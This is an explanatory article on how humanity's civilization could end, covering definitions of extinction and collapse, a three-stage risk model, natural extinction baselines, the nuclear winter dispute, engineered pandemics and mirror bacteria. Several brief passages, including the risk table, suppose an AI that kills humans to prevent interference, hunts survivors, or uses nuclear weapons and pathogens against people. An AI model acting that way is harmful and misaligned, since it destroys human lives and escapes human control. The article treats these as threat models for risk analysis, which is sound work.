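# How a Technological Civilization Could Go Extinct: Self-Destruction, Resource Exhaustion, an Uninhabitable Planet or War with Its Own AI

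## What it means for a technological civilization to end

A technological civilization is a society with industry, science and machines powerful enough to alter its whole planet. Humanity is the only known example, and its ability to end itself is recent. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that before the mid-twentieth century humanity had probably faced no significant threat to its survival, apart from the rare asteroid or comet large enough to destroy the species. Nuclear weapons changed that, and genetic engineering, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) have since added to the threats.

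Most proposed endings follow one of four paths. A civilization may destroy itself with nuclear or biological weapons. It may exhaust the resources it runs on and then fail to rebuild. It may make its planet uninhabitable, or it may build AI systems that fight it, exterminate it, or take over the world without a war. These endings would kill very different numbers of people, and recovery would be far more feasible after some than after others, so the word "end" needs a careful definition.

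### Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe

A species goes extinct when every member dies, or when too few remain to sustain a population. *Homo erectus*, a human species that once lived across much of Africa and Asia, is extinct in this sense, though it never had a civilization.

Collapse is the loss of industry, government and most of the population, with survivors remaining. The only historical cases are regional and much milder. Egypt's Old Kingdom collapsed about 4,200 years ago, and *Resilience to global catastrophe* (Baum, 2018) lists the causes that historians suspect: a succession struggle after the long reign of the pharaoh Pepi II, destruction by Akkadian armies and a catastrophic failure of the Nile. Egyptians went on living along the river, and later dynasties reunited the country.

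An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. One of Bostrom's examples is a world government that halts technological progress for good and uses surveillance or mind control to make revolt hopeless. This could happen without any deaths and with factories still running. A collapse that killed billions of people would not count if their descendants eventually rebuilt. Bostrom calls such disasters "endurable", but adds that this does not mean they are acceptable or minor.

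The third term is also the most contested. To say that humanity has lost its potential, people need a view of what that potential was worth, whereas they can settle whether a species is extinct by looking for survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports the criticism that Bostrom's picture of a desirable future draws heavily on transhumanism, the movement for remaking human beings through technology, and that most people alive would probably not share his picture.

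### When an AI outlives its makers

If AI systems killed every human but kept running the mines, power stations and rockets, humanity would be extinct. It is much less clear whether its civilization would have ended, because its industry and science would remain.

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Taken literally, "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes an intelligent machine built on Earth, so a machine that killed everyone and kept running would not have annihilated it. Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) in two categories. The first is sudden extinction, where his example is a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The second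 covers futures in which something advanced survives but serves faulty goals.

Astronomers who look for signals from other stars use a different standard. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) defines a civilization's lifetime as the time during which it can communicate across interstellar distances, and treats its "death" and its "silencing" as the same event. A civilization would therefore count as alive if only its machines survived and kept transmitting, and as dead if its people lived contentedly but gave up radio. In such cases it seems best to judge separately whether the species and its industry have survived.

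### From the Drake equation to bangs and crunches

Astronomers took up the subject first. In 1961 Frank Drake wrote an equation for the number of civilizations in the galaxy capable of interstellar communication. In its shortest form, the number equals the rate at which such civilizations appear multiplied by L, their average lifetime. If one appears every hundred years and each lasts a thousand years, about ten exist at any time. If each lasts ten million years, about a hundred thousand do. Sebastian von Hoerner in 1961, and Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan in 1966, concluded that the precision of the estimate depended mainly on L, according to *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. Astronomers could study stars and planets with telescopes, but their only example for estimating L was our own civilization, which had not ended.

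A civilization's technological phase could be short without ending in catastrophe. Von Hoerner thought it most probable that the present dominance of science and technology was one stage in a long series, and that other interests, which nobody can now predict, would replace it. A civilization that changed in this way would drop out of Drake's count.

Bostrom (2002) considered our own civilization rather than the average one, and sorted the possible disasters by outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop much further, for instance because a collapse has destroyed its technology and earlier generations have used up the easily extracted coal, oil and ores. "Shrieks" and "whimpers" are advanced futures that turn out badly. Bostrom considered a crunch much less probable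 than a bang. He also ranked the bangs roughly by likelihood, as a basis for discussion, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and runaway global warming last. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later reworked the scheme.

One problem with classifying disasters by outcome is that the same war can fall into either class. An all-out nuclear exchange is a bang if it kills everyone and may be a crunch if it does not. Deciding which it is requires following the disaster from beginning to end.

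### Three stages of a catastrophe

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides humanity's defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from spreading across the world, and resilience keeps some people alive afterwards and able to recover. Harmful events happen all the time, but these defences stop almost all of them before they come close to killing everyone. Any account of human extinction therefore has to explain how the catastrophe begins, how it becomes worldwide and how it reaches the last survivors.

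A catastrophe can begin in nature, with a few people, or with many. A small group may fail to foresee the harm, foresee it but have an accident, or intend it. Millions of people may cause harm without knowing it, as they did for many decades by burning fossil fuels, or they may know but fail to coordinate, or be at war.

Disasters also reach a global scale in several ways. A large asteroid strike affects the whole world almost at once, leaving no time to respond while the damage is small. Other disasters grow by leverage, in which a single step multiplies the damage enormously, as when a few people in a chain of command launch an arsenal. An epidemic cascades through many moderate steps, and at each one the authorities have another chance to interrupt it.

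Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find that a catastrophe could reach the last survivors in only a few ways. The harm may be everywhere people could be, such as a poison spread through the whole atmosphere. People may carry it with them, as with a virus that has a long incubation period, though it would still have to reach submarine crews, disaster shelters and isolated peoples. An intelligent agent, human or machine, may hunt for whoever is left. Otherwise, the survivors would have to die out more slowly, because their surroundings no longer support them or because they have lost an ability they need in the long run.

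The table lists the five cases that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify. "Nuclear winter" means years of cold and darkness caused by soot that rises from burning cities high into the atmosphere.

| Case | How it begins | How it becomes worldwide | How it reaches the last survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered disease | Malice | Cascade from person to person | People carry it everywhere |
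| An asteroid strike darkens the sky | Nature | Worldwide at once | Crops fail for too long |
| A false alarm sets off nuclear war and nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage of the arsenals | Crops fail for too long |
| A proxy war escalates to nuclear war and civilization never recovers | Conflict | Leverage of the arsenals | A later disaster kills people who no longer have the technology to avert it |
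| An AI improves unexpectedly fast and kills humans to prevent interference | Unforeseen harm | Leverage of one technical advance | The AI seeks them out |

The two nuclear cases involve the same weapons but end quite differently, so a measure that helps in one, such as storing food, may do little in the other.

The stages also give a formula. Let c be the probability that the catastrophe starts, g the probability that it becomes global once it has started, and e the probability that it causes extinction once it is global. The probability of extinction is then

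p = c × g × e.

In an invented example, a war with a 10% chance of starting, a 50% chance of then going global and a 0.1% chance of then killing everyone has p equal to 1 in 20,000. A weapon with a 1% chance of being used, the same 50% chance of its use going global and a 10% chance of then killing everyone has p equal to 1 in 2,000. The weapon is the greater danger to the species, but a ranking based only on the first stage would put the war first.

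Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out interactions between risks, and that two disasters in quick succession might cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone.

### How many survivors are enough

The last stage is hard to reach because the world has about 8 billion people. A catastrophe that killed 99% of them would leave 80 million alive, one that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000, and one that killed 99.9999% would still leave 8,000.

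Conservation biologists call the smallest population with a good chance of surviving the minimum viable population. It depends on the species, the time span and the acceptable risk, so there is no single figure for humans. A well-known rule of thumb, proposed by the geneticist Ian Franklin in 1980, is that an effective population of 50 is needed to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run, and 500 to keep enough genetic variation for the long run. "Effective" refers to an idealized population in which everyone has an equal chance of leaving offspring. In wild animals the effective population is often closer to a tenth of the actual one, so an effective population of 500 would require about 5,000 individuals. Some geneticists have since argued for doubling Franklin's numbers. A few thousand people may therefore be enough to continue the species, and 800,000 is far above any of these thresholds.

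One reason to be careful with this comparison is that a population, in the biologist's sense, consists of people who can meet. If deaths were spread evenly, a city of a million would have a hundred survivors and a town of ten thousand would have one, and many of them might never find a larger group. Real disasters are usually uneven, which helps the species for a given death toll, because 50,000 people on a single untouched island have a better chance of keeping it going than the same number scattered over six continents.

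The other reason concerns the cause of death. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a process able to kill 99.9999% of people must be able to reach almost everyone. The arithmetic assumes that the killing stops at a chosen percentage, but an agent that wanted nobody left would keep going, whereas an asteroid winter would not seek out survivors. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the known threats concludes that total extinction would be very hard to cause, even for several of them combined.

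### The natural baseline

Humans could also go extinct from natural causes, and the chance of that gives a baseline for judging the other risks. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates this chance from how long humans have already survived. The method does not rely on a list of hazards, so it covers natural dangers that nobody has identified yet.

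Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed a constant hazard rate μ, the chance of extinction per year, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the rate were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in ten; at 1 in 14,000 a year, it would be about one in a million. They conclude with modest confidence that the rate is below 1 in 87,000, and with near certainty that it is below 1 in 14,000. Their most quoted figure, below 1 in 870,000 a year, applies the one-in-ten standard to the 2 million years of the genus *Homo*. Over a century, that comes to less than 1 in 8,700.

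The longer record gives a tighter bound, but it is less relevant to the question because the genus survived while several species within it died out. The highest mammal extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is slightly above 1 in 870,000, though well below the two more cautious bounds. The 200,000-year figures are probably safer to rely on.

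This calculation may also be biased, because only survivors can do it. If humans had died out early, nobody would be here to notice the short record, so a long one might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this selection effect and found that it shifts the bounds by less than a factor of two in their simplest model. It becomes severe only if science almost certainly had to take a very long and nearly fixed time to develop after the first humans appeared, and they consider this implausible.

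The bound applies only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined, so it doesn't cover nuclear weapons or AI, for which the published probabilities rest largely on expert judgement. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, has argued that it may mislead even about natural hazards. As ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the objection, the estimate leaves out how old threats interact with the fragilities of modern society. A solar storm that could now black out a continent would not have harmed early humans, who had no electricity grid. In his 2018 chapter, Baum stresses that today's tightly connected global networks, advanced technology and population of more than seven billion set this civilization far apart from any that has fallen before.

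Snyder-Beattie and colleagues grant part of this. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a military could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. But they reply that anyone who puts the chance of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the baseline risk at least 14 times, or 870 times on the tightest bound, and that humans would then be causing most of the risk.

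This seems a fair answer for extinction, but it is a weak one for collapse, because there was no civilization for nearly all of those 200,000 years, and an industrial one has existed for only the last few centuries. A solar storm that shut down every grid on Earth could ruin the present civilization and still leave many times the few thousand people the species needs to survive, including some who already farm without electricity.

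## Nuclear war and the winter after it

Nuclear war is the clearest example of how a civilization could collapse without its species going extinct. An all-out war between the United States and Russia could destroy most of the large cities in both countries within days. The effect on other countries would depend mainly on how smoke from the burning cities changed the climate, which scientists have debated for more than forty years.

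### Arsenals and treaties

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and available for use, and Russia and the United States owned around 83% of them. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the usable stockpile about 130 warheads higher than a year earlier. China, with around 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal fastest.

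New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and in June SIPRI noted that no agreement had replaced it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 remains in force, but on 22 May 2026 its members ended a third consecutive review conference without agreeing on a final document.

A nuclear war could begin with a deliberate attack, a false alarm or a smaller conflict that escalates. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Even in a full exchange, the explosions would directly damage only the countries under attack and their neighbours, but smoke could make the catastrophe worldwide.

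### Deaths from blast, fallout and famine

The most detailed estimates of a worldwide famine come from a 2022 comparison of six possible wars by climate, crop and fishery modellers, led from Rutgers University. In the largest war, 4,400 weapons explode over cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. Each weapon has a yield of 100 kilotons, nearly seven times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The other five wars are between India and Pakistan.

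| Soot in the upper atmosphere (million tonnes) | War | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
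| 47 | India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 | United States and allies, Russia, China | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

In every row, famine threatens many times more people than the bombs kill, and most of those at risk live in countries that took no part in the war. Some people are counted in both of the last two columns, because the modellers did not subtract the war dead from the population that needs food.

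Fallout would add to the direct deaths. A weapon that explodes at or near the ground throws up radioactive debris, and the heavier particles come down within about 24 hours. Their radiation fades quickly. A standard rule of thumb is that the dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour. Finer particles spread around the world but come down much later and far more thinly. Fallout could therefore kill many people in and near the warring countries, but it is unlikely to kill the last survivors on another continent.

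The largest scenario may also be too large. It uses more warheads than all nine nuclear-armed states together had deployed in January 2026. The biggest war considered in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered, uses 2,000 warheads, less than half as many. The review's committee thought a country more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

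A nuclear war with half as many warheads could still produce well over half the smoke if commanders aimed at cities. In the Rutgers scenarios, the soot per weapon falls as the number of weapons rises, from about 150,000 tonnes when 250 weapons hit Indian and Pakistani cities to 94,000 tonnes when 500 do, and only 34,000 tonnes in the 4,400-weapon war. This is presumably because the first weapons go to the cities with the most to burn. Warheads aimed mostly at missile silos in open country would produce far less smoke.

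### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can start fires kilometres away. The blast wave that follows puts out some of them and starts others in the rubble. If there is enough to burn and the wind is light, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air draws in air from all sides and almost everything inside burns. The firestorm at Hiroshima may have released ten times as much energy as the bomb. Evidence from more than 60 fires started by incendiary raids in the Second World War suggests that a firestorm needs over 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) cites this threshold.

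The rising column carries soot upward. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow remove soot within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins about 12 kilometres up in the middle latitudes and about 15 in the tropics, has almost no rain and little vertical mixing, so soot that gets there can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the dark particles, which warm the surrounding air and rise further. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose this way, travelled around the world and lasted for many months. That smoke contained between 6,000 and 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the largest war scenario has at least 7,500 times as much.

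Soot high in the atmosphere blocks sunlight and cools the land below. The Rutgers modellers found that 5 million tonnes of soot would cool the air over the world's croplands by up to 1.5°C. With 150 million tonnes, the air would cool by up to 14.8°C, and the coldest period would come within two years of the war. The planet as a whole was about 5°C colder than today during the last ice age, although that average includes the oceans, which change temperature less than farmland does. The cooling from the soot would last more than ten years. Monsoon rains would weaken, and damage to the ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light through.

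Crops then mature late or suffer from cold before they ripen. In the smallest scenario, the world loses about 7% of the calories from its main crops over the first five years, more than in any drop since international records began in 1961. The loss reaches about 50% with 47 million tonnes of soot, and about 90% in the third and fourth years with 150 million. Losses are worst in the high northern latitudes, where Russia, the United States and other major grain exporters are located.

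### What the famine estimates assume

The modellers estimated how many people would go hungry by first putting the soot into a global climate model. They fed its temperature, rainfall and sunlight results into a crop model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and its ocean results into a model of the world's fisheries. They applied the average loss for the four crops to all other crops. The population and diet data were from 2010, when the countries in the analysis had 6.7 billion people. The modellers ran the climate model only once for each scenario with more than 5 million tonnes of soot.

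The modellers also had to guess how people would behave. They assumed that exporting countries would keep their food, so trade would stop, and that stored food would run out in the first year. They tried several responses for livestock, and the table uses the one in which people eat half of the grain once fed to animals and keep raising animals on the other half. Each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can, and the rest get nothing. The last column therefore counts the people whom the harvest could not support under very efficient rationing, which is not quite a forecast of deaths.

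Trade is the most important of these assumptions in the smaller wars. If countries shared food equally, and people ate all the animal feed and wasted nothing at home, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. So most of the 2.5 billion deaths in that scenario would result from a failure to share. It is hard to imagine governments sharing so well during a famine, though. Sharing could not feed everyone after the largest war, because the world would have only about a fifth of its normal calories.

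The estimate of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan also depends on the weapons being large. Redfern and colleagues think India may have 100-kiloton warheads because it tested a weapon of nearly 50 kilotons in 1998. With 50-kiloton weapons, the estimate falls to 1.4 billion.

### The dispute over soot

All these numbers depend on soot reaching the stratosphere, and scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that enough of it would. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) simulated the smallest war in the table, from the fireballs to the fires to the global climate. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual figure of 5 million. The vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removes it, and none of the runs produced a nuclear winter.

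They also simulated 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, and the climate responded much as it had in earlier studies. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about the effects of soot at that height, but disagree about what would burn, how fiercely, and how far the smoke would rise.

Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers, and his colleagues objected that the simulated Los Alamos fires had too little fuel. Reisner's group had used a suburb of Atlanta because it lacked data on Indian and Pakistani cities. Redfern and colleagues estimated that the target area, around a country club, held about 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre, a small fraction of what a firestorm seems to need. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner's group conceded that no firestorm had formed and ran further simulations with more fuel. One, with more than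 700 kilograms per square metre, produced a firestorm with winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but the group still did not find much soot reaching the stratosphere. It also argued that firestorms are unlikely in the dense cities of India and Pakistan, where most buildings are concrete. Robock's side replies that the contents of concrete buildings still burn.

The two groups also disagreed about the wind speed. Critics put it at 6 metres per second or more, too strong for a firestorm, whereas Reisner's group gave 2.4 metres per second at the surface, weak enough to allow one. The two figures may be for different heights.

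The objection about moisture seems the most serious. The Los Alamos plume was dry, but real air contains water vapour, which releases heat when it condenses into cloud. Rising dry air cools by about 10°C per kilometre, while the surrounding air gets colder by only about 6°C, so a dry plume loses about 4°C of its extra warmth with each kilometre. To climb the 14 kilometres from the top of the surface layer to the tropical stratosphere, it must start out nearly 60°C warmer than its surroundings, and more if it mixes with cooler air on the way. Simulated dry firestorm plumes have less than half that temperature difference, but moist ones can reach the stratosphere.

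Redfern and colleagues likewise found that humidity lifted smoke more than any other weather condition did, while faster winds kept it lower. Their simulated fires burned logging debris and had too little fuel for a firestorm, so the result applies more directly to forests than to cities. Moisture could also weaken a nuclear winter, because the clouds that lift soot may rain it out. Reisner's group agreed that the matter needs more research.

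Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, got a result between the two positions. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) modelled each fire plume from the same hundred weapons and fed the soot into a climate model. Simulated fires in dense cities cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, according to ZME Science, while suburban fires had little or no effect. The Livermore scientists called it a worst case to assume that all hundred explosions would start fires like Hiroshima's.

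*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) attributes much of the dispute to institutional interests, since weapons laboratories benefit from a policy that treats nuclear weapons as usable. Those interests are real, but they do not explain why Livermore, itself a weapons laboratory, found substantial cooling. The fuel in the target cities seems to explain more of the disagreement.

Reisner's simulations covered a hundred small weapons, and it is unclear how far they apply to a war with forty times as many weapons and much larger fires. If only a tenth of the 150 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, that would still be about as much as in the second row of the table, where more than 900 million people go without food. The danger of worldwide famine would disappear only if the Los Alamos results held so strongly for a full exchange that much less than a tenth of the soot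 rose that high.

### The National Academies and the United Nations panel

In June 2025 the National Academies published a reassessment requested by Congress, but it did not settle the dispute. The committee did no modelling of its own, did not link particular wars to particular outcomes, and had no mandate to assess fallout. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets to the effect on society. The largest gaps concern the fires and their emissions, and how people would respond. Researchers have poor data on how much combustible material modern cities contain, and they do not know how much soot rain would remove.

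According to Ross's summary, the committee found broad agreement that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the world substantially, but conflicting evidence on whether the soot would rise that high. These findings are not enough to confidently predict or dismiss nuclear winter. The committee recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

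A United Nations panel is now studying the same subject, including fallout, in the UN's first broad study of this kind since 1988. The General Assembly decided to create the panel in December 2024. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, counted 144 states in favour, with Britain, France and Russia among those against. New India Abroad reported that the 21 members include Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The panel consulted governments and outside experts in New York on 30 April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). The *Session Program* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) listed a meeting in Geneva for 14–18 September. The panel's report is due in 2027.

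### Who would be left

Even in the worst row of the table, about 1.36 billion people have enough food. If all 360 million direct deaths came from that group, which is too pessimistic, about a billion people would remain, and the species could probably continue with a few thousand.

Many of the survivors would be in the Southern Hemisphere, which has slightly less smoke in the simulations. Without trade, wheat would supply nearly half of Australia's calories, and in the model it grows better there than before the war or only slightly worse. New Zealand also loses less food than most countries. India, which no one attacks in the 150-million-tonne scenario, keeps about a third of its food supply. Most other countries could feed less than a quarter of their people.

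Australia's good result is uncertain. The modellers used spring wheat to represent all wheat and left out killing frosts, and they expected both Australia and New Zealand to receive refugees from hungrier countries. Farms there would also have to manage without much of the imported fuel, fertilizer and machinery they use now.

Other foods could help, including some that need little or no sunlight. Farmers could plant more cold-tolerant crops, build greenhouses, and grow seaweed or mushrooms. Factories could make sugar from wood and other plant fibre, or raise protein-rich microbes on natural gas or hydrogen. The famine estimates leave out these "resilient foods", which would be hard to produce on a large scale by the second year. Feeding 5.3 billion people 1,911 kilocalories a day would take about a billion tonnes of dry food a year, assuming 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram. Feeding 5,000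 people the same diet would take about a thousand tonnes. It is therefore uncertain whether resilient foods could prevent mass famine, but they are a very promising way to keep some people alive.

The estimated death toll also leaves out much that would raise it. The crop model does not account for stronger ultraviolet light, radioactive soil, or shortages of fertilizer, seed and pollinating insects. The famine figures don't include deaths from disease or from the breakdown of hospitals and water supplies. Other omissions would lower the toll, since there would be fewer people to feed after the war and farmers would adapt. Nobody has shown which omissions would have the larger effect. But the harmful ones would lead to extinction only if they killed almost all of the remaining billion people, including those far from any target.

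This is why most analysts don't predict extinction, and why RAND researchers doubted that even a hostile AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons alone. Larger arsenals might not make extinction much more likely, since the dimming may level off once the smoke is thick enough, according to the National Academies.

Some people do expect nuclear war to cause human extinction. Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reports that Tomonaga, an atomic-bomb survivor and the UN panel's deputy chair, said he hoped science would show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". The panel has yet to publish evidence for this. A better argument for the minority view is that the models could be missing something important. For example, the cold might outlast the soot because spreading snow and ice reflect sunlight. The National Academies mention possible long-lasting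 ice-age conditions. But humans survived the last ice age with stone tools, so a new one would have to combine with other harms to cause extinction.

Extinction could also come much later if the survivors never regained their technology, as in the proxy-war case that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe. This seems the most plausible way for a nuclear war to end the species.

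## Engineered diseases and mirror bacteria

A pathogen reproduces, unlike a bomb, so a few infected people can start a catastrophe that reaches every continent. Epidemics have killed a larger share of some populations than any war has. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas. Millions still survived there. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could end the species by itself.

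### Why natural pandemics leave survivors

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. R₀ is roughly the number of people a patient infects per day multiplied by the number of days the patient is infectious. If each patient infected 0.3 people a day for 20 days, for example, R₀ would be 6. If the same disease killed its victims in three days, R₀ would be 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink because each patient would infect fewer than one person on average.

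This trade-off between killing and spreading defeated an attempt to destroy Australia's wild rabbits. In 1950 Australian scientists released the virus that causes myxomatosis, which at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had largely replaced it because they left rabbits alive and infectious for longer. The rabbits also evolved resistance, and Australia still has many of them. The trade-off is only a tendency, though, and it is weak for diseases that kill long after their hosts have passed them on, because those deaths do little to slow the spread.

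Even a very contagious disease usually misses some people. In the simplest model of a single epidemic, everyone mixes evenly and contacts become rarer as people die. The share s of the population that never catches the disease then satisfies

s = e^(−R₀(1 − s)).

With an R₀ of 3, about 6% of people escape infection, or about 480 million today. With an R₀ of 5.5, about 0.4% escape, or more than 30 million. Even if every infection were fatal, 30 million survivors would be thousands of times more than the species needs. The number would be lower if the disease kept returning, or if survivors gathered in towns and met as many people as before, and higher if people hid from each other or lived far away, as those on remote islands and in deep forest already do.

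Genetic variety helps too. People differ widely in the genes that help the immune system recognise an infection, so a strain that evades one person's immune system may do badly against another's.

### What engineering could change

Natural selection favours strains that spread, whether or not they kill. Someone designing a disease might want it to kill, and could in principle make it deadlier without limiting its spread as much, or help it evade immunity that people already have. An attacker could also release a disease in several places at once, leaving less time to respond than a natural outbreak in one town. Releasing several diseases together would weaken the protection that genetic variety gives, and RAND researchers have considered an AI that uses pathogens this way.

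Engineering a pathogen could not easily overcome the distance that protects remote populations. The pathogen would also keep evolving after its release, quite possibly into something milder, and its makers could not test beforehand how it would behave in a worldwide pandemic.

Few people would want to cause human extinction, but there have been some. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to kill everyone except its several thousand members. It tried to make a biological weapon and failed, though it killed people with nerve gas. States have had far more capable biological weapons programmes, despite the treaty that now bans them. Published estimates of the chance that an engineered disease will cause extinction range from "extremely low" to the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 30 this century.

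### The wildfire and the stealth pandemic

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw et al., 2023) describes two ways in which a disease could bring down society. One is a "wildfire" pandemic, which is visibly deadly and spreads very fast. The paper defines it as having a fatality rate above 20% and an R₀ above 5.5, the top of its likely range for the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. Most people could stay at home, but only while others kept supplying food, water, electricity and law enforcement. If too many of these workers died, fell ill or refused to come in, households would run short, people would go out for supplies, and the virus would spread further. Fear alone could start this, even while cases were falling.

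Vaccines would probably come too late. Omicron infected about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of its discovery, and even the US government's very ambitious target is to make a vaccine widely available in 130 days. People might also refuse to go to work with only ordinary masks for protection. N95 masks are supposed to block 95% of particles, but they blocked only 79% to 90% of coronavirus particles even when people wore them correctly.

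Gopal and colleagues therefore want governments to stockpile equipment that blows sterile air over the wearer's face, ideally at about $200 a set. The first sets would go to workers in food, water, power and policing, and to those making more sets. If there were too few, hospital staff would get theirs later, because society would keep running without their work, although many patients would die.

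Nobody knows how frightened workers would behave, which is the weak point of this scenario. Most essential workers kept going during COVID-19, but that disease killed only about 0.25% of humanity. Gopal and colleagues list the link between fatality rate and willingness to work as an open question.

In a "stealth" pandemic, the virus infects most of humankind while causing mild symptoms or none, and disables or kills people years later. It would almost certainly go unnoticed today, because doctors rarely sequence the viruses of patients with colds. But any virus that infects the whole world has to spread roughly exponentially at first. Laboratories could sequence the genetic material in sewage from airports and aircraft, and look for any fragment that keeps becoming more common, even an unknown one. Governments would then have to persuade people to take precautions against a disease that had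 not yet made anyone seriously ill.

Neither kind of pandemic is likely to arise naturally. Gopal and colleagues put the chance of a natural wildfire pandemic at no more than 0.1% a year, since only one disease in about four thousand years may have been both deadly and contagious enough. They know of no natural disease that meets their definition of stealth. If the blueprint for a wildfire disease were widely available and many suppliers still sold synthetic DNA without screening orders, they think the annual chance of a deliberate wildfire pandemic could be much higher, between a low single-digit and a low double-digit percentage. That estimate relies on a short record of past attacks.

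Both scenarios end in collapse but leave many survivors. Gopal and colleagues expect that the loss of the workers who make and deliver fertilizer would alone starve 3 billion people. If a wildfire disease also infected everyone and killed 20% of them, another 1.6 billion would die, and more than 3 billion would remain. A deadlier disease would leave fewer survivors, but it would still have to reach them to cause extinction.

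### Bacteria built in reverse

Mirror bacteria could be harder to escape, because they would not need people to spread. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Chemists call this property chirality. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules together. A mirror bacterium would therefore have to be built, which nobody has done.

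Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but cannot digest it. In *Science* in December 2024, 38 researchers, some of whom had hoped to create mirror life, warned that immune systems might have similar trouble with mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune cells recognise bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, cut up the bacteria's proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably provoke antibodies.

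Ordinary bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system kills them. If the immune system failed to kill mirror bacteria, they might multiply inside the body, living on nutrients that have no handedness. They would not need to be adapted to a particular host, so the same bacterium could infect many species. The immune systems of plants and insects seem to share this weakness, although scientists know less about them.

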